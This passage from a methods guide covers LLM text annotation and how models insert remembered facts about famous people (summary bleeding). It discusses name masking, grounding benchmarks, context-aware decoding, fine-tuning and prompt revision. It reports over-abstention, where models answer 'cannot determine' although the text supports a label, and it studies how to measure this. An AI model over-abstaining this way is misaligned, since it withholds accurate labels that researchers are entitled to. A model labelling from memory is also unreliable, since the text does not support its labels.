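Masking also requires software that finds names reliably, because every missed name leaves the cue in the text. The earlier corpus had 12,000 articles that were about well-known people but didn't indicate an occupation. If the software misses the name in 5 per cent of them, 600 articles still contain it, and at GPT's rate of 17 per cent about 100 unsupported occupations will remain. That is far fewer than the original 2,040, but a researcher should check a sample of the masked texts for surnames, nicknames and titles of famous works.

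Masking has the same limits whether it is used as a remedy or as a test. A model may still recognise a famous text from its wording, and a summary can still reveal that "[PERSON 1]" later poisons "[PERSON 2]".

### Choosing a model by its grounding score

Changing the model can work better than changing the prompt. In the audit, switching from GPT to Claude or Gemini would have removed the remembered occupations, ages and countries without any masking.

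Grounding benchmarks, which measure how well a model keeps to a supplied document, seem a natural guide to that choice. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best known, FACTS Grounding. A model receives a document and a request, such as a question or an instruction to summarise, and writes a long answer. Three other models then judge whether the document supports the answer. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, the benchmark has 1,719 examples with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and the leading model at launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6 per cent.

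*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version that uses the same prompts with newer judges, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

A high FACTS score is weak evidence that a model will avoid summary bleeding. The benchmark's requests had to be answerable from the document, so it doesn't test the situation in which GPT failed. The requests also had to avoid tone and the author's intent, which are close to the stance and sentiment labels that names influence most. And a long answer, unlike an annotation form, can leave out anything the document doesn't cover.

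A small test on the project's own material is more useful. A researcher can give each candidate model 300 passages that name famous people but don't contain the answer. If a model abstains every time, the rule of three puts its error rate on such passages below about 1 per cent.

### Changing how the model chooses its words

The remaining measures intervene in the model itself. To choose each token, a model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which adjusts these scores. It runs the model once with the passage and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

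score = (1 + α) × logit with the passage − α × logit without it

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and an α of 0 leaves the scores unchanged. Suppose a passage describes a famous actor's garden but doesn't mention acting. To keep the example simple, each label is a single token and α is 0.5.

| Label | Logit with the passage | Logit without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
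| Cannot determine | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.0 |

The adjustment changes the model's most likely label from "actor" to "cannot determine", because the passage made "cannot determine" more likely and "actor" less likely. If these were the only two options, the probability of "actor" would fall from 62 to 38 per cent. Any α above 0.25 would reverse the order of the two labels.

In annotation, the prompt without the passage must still name the actor. Otherwise the model's output won't reflect what it learned about the actor in training, and the subtraction can't remove that influence.

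Shi and colleagues tested the method on models that are now old. With α set to 1, LLaMA-30B's share of correct answers on altered passages rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent.

#### What later tests found

When Lee and colleagues tried context-aware decoding on their six newer models, average scores rose by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted known facts but fell by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. The method boosts answers that the passage makes more likely. An answer that already has a high probability without the passage gets little boost, because the passage barely changes that probability.

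For example, one passage listed 1960 among the years the United States won Olympic gold in ice hockey. When asked for a year, Llama 3.1 8B normally answered "1960", but with context-aware decoding it answered "not provided". In annotation, this kind of error could remove correct labels for the people the model knows best. A study might then undercount the stated occupations of famous people, whereas labelling from memory would overcount them.

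Lee and colleagues developed an alternative that compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one. The adjusted score is

score = full + 1.0 × (full − ignore version) + 0.5 × (full − unrelated version)

where each term is the logarithm of a token's probability under that prompt. This raised scores by 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 points on ordinary ones.

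They also tested the method on passages that lacked the answer, which is closer to the problem in annotation. The share of correct "unknown" replies rose from 44.1 to 50.0 per cent. The gain was consistent across all six models, but half of the replies were still wrong. The method takes about 3.1 times as much computing and time as ordinary decoding.

Both methods need the model's scores for possible tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. Tao and Agrawal (2026) therefore could not run methods of this kind on the two OpenAI models in their study, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*. Context-aware decoding is mainly an option for researchers who run an open model themselves.

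Tao and Agrawal's method would be a poor choice for annotation. It protects a model's correct answers from unhelpful passages. When a passage barely changes the model's prediction and the model is confident without it, the method uses the answer the model would have given without the passage. This is sensible for factual questions, but for the garden passage it could restore "entertainment".

#### Further training

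Training a model to follow its sources is the most expensive measure. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write practice questions and passages, then trains a model on them by rewarding good answers. Some passages contradict common sense, so the model can't earn the reward by recalling facts.

A single annotation project may need much less. Törnberg reports that training an open model on as few as 50 to 100 hand-labelled examples can give excellent results. To reduce summary bleeding, some of those examples should name famous people and be labelled "cannot determine". Otherwise the training could have the same weakness as Zhou and colleagues' ordinary worked examples.

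### A prompt before and after

This made-up prompt contains several of the problems described above:

> You are an expert on famous people. Accuracy is essential, and specialists will check your work.
>
> Background: from a magazine profile of the singer Sheryl Crow.
>
> What is this person's occupation? Choose entertainment, sport, politics or science.
>
> Text: "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden."

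The background line reveals the answer, and the list of labels has no option for abstaining. The role of "expert on famous people" encourages the model to use outside knowledge about them. Google Cloud warns that Gemini will sometimes ignore other instructions to maintain an assigned persona.

A revised version could read:

> Text: "[PERSON 1] likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden."
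>
> What occupation does the text give for [PERSON 1]?
>
> First copy the exact words that show what work this person does, or write "none". Then choose one label: entertainment, sport, politics, science, other occupation, cannot determine.
>
> You may draw conclusions from the text, using basic facts that an average English speaker knows. A label is accurate only if the text supports it. "Cannot determine" is the correct label when the text does not show what work the person does.
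>
> Do not use anything else you know about the people in the text. A name is not evidence of an occupation.

The prohibitions come last, as Google Cloud recommends. The permission to draw conclusions should keep the model from treating them as a ban on inference. If masking isn't possible, the researcher can restore the name and add a namesake reminder. Nobody has tested this exact combination, and it may contain more instructions than some models need. A researcher can try removing instructions one at a time and keep the shortest version that works.

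### Watching for over-abstention

Any of these measures can cause over-abstention, where the model chooses "cannot determine" although the text supports a label. Zhou and colleagues saw this in a small model, Llama 2 7B, with three worked examples in the prompt. Adding Bob's opinion and an instruction raised its correct "I don't know" answers from 69.4 to 91.8 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on questions that the documents did answer from 56.5 to 43.5 per cent. Someone checking only overall accuracy would have missed this drop, because it rose slightly, from 62.2 to 64.9 per cent.

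Even a low rate of over-abstention can outweigh a remedy's benefit, because most corpora contain many more passages with an answer than without one. Suppose 12,000 passages lack an occupation and 60,000 state one. Eliminating a 17 per cent error rate on the passages without an occupation removes 2,040 unsupported labels. If the remedy also makes the model abstain on 4 per cent of the passages that state one, the dataset loses 2,400 good labels.

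Which kind of error does more harm depends on how the labels are used. If the missing labels are spread evenly across the corpus, they lower every group's count by a similar proportion, whereas labels from memory inflate the counts only for famous people. A researcher comparing the two groups might therefore reasonably accept the 2,400 missing labels, though someone who needs a complete list of stated occupations might not.

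A test set should therefore include passages with and without an answer. Each passage should go through the whole procedure, including any masking.

| Test passage | Correct label | Likely cause of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden." | Cannot determine | Memory, or a name that the masking missed |
| "Sheryl Crow is a plumber in Winnipeg." | Other occupation | Memory, if the model chooses "entertainment" |
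| "Sheryl Crow sings for a living." | Entertainment | Over-abstention |
| "Sheryl Crow spent the day rewiring a customer's kitchen." | Other occupation | Over-abstention caused by too strict a ban on inference |

The results should include separate rates for passages that lack the answer, passages that state it and passages that only imply it. The last group needs particular attention because a prompt that forbids too much inference may work perfectly on plainly stated jobs and still miss implied ones, such as the electrician's.
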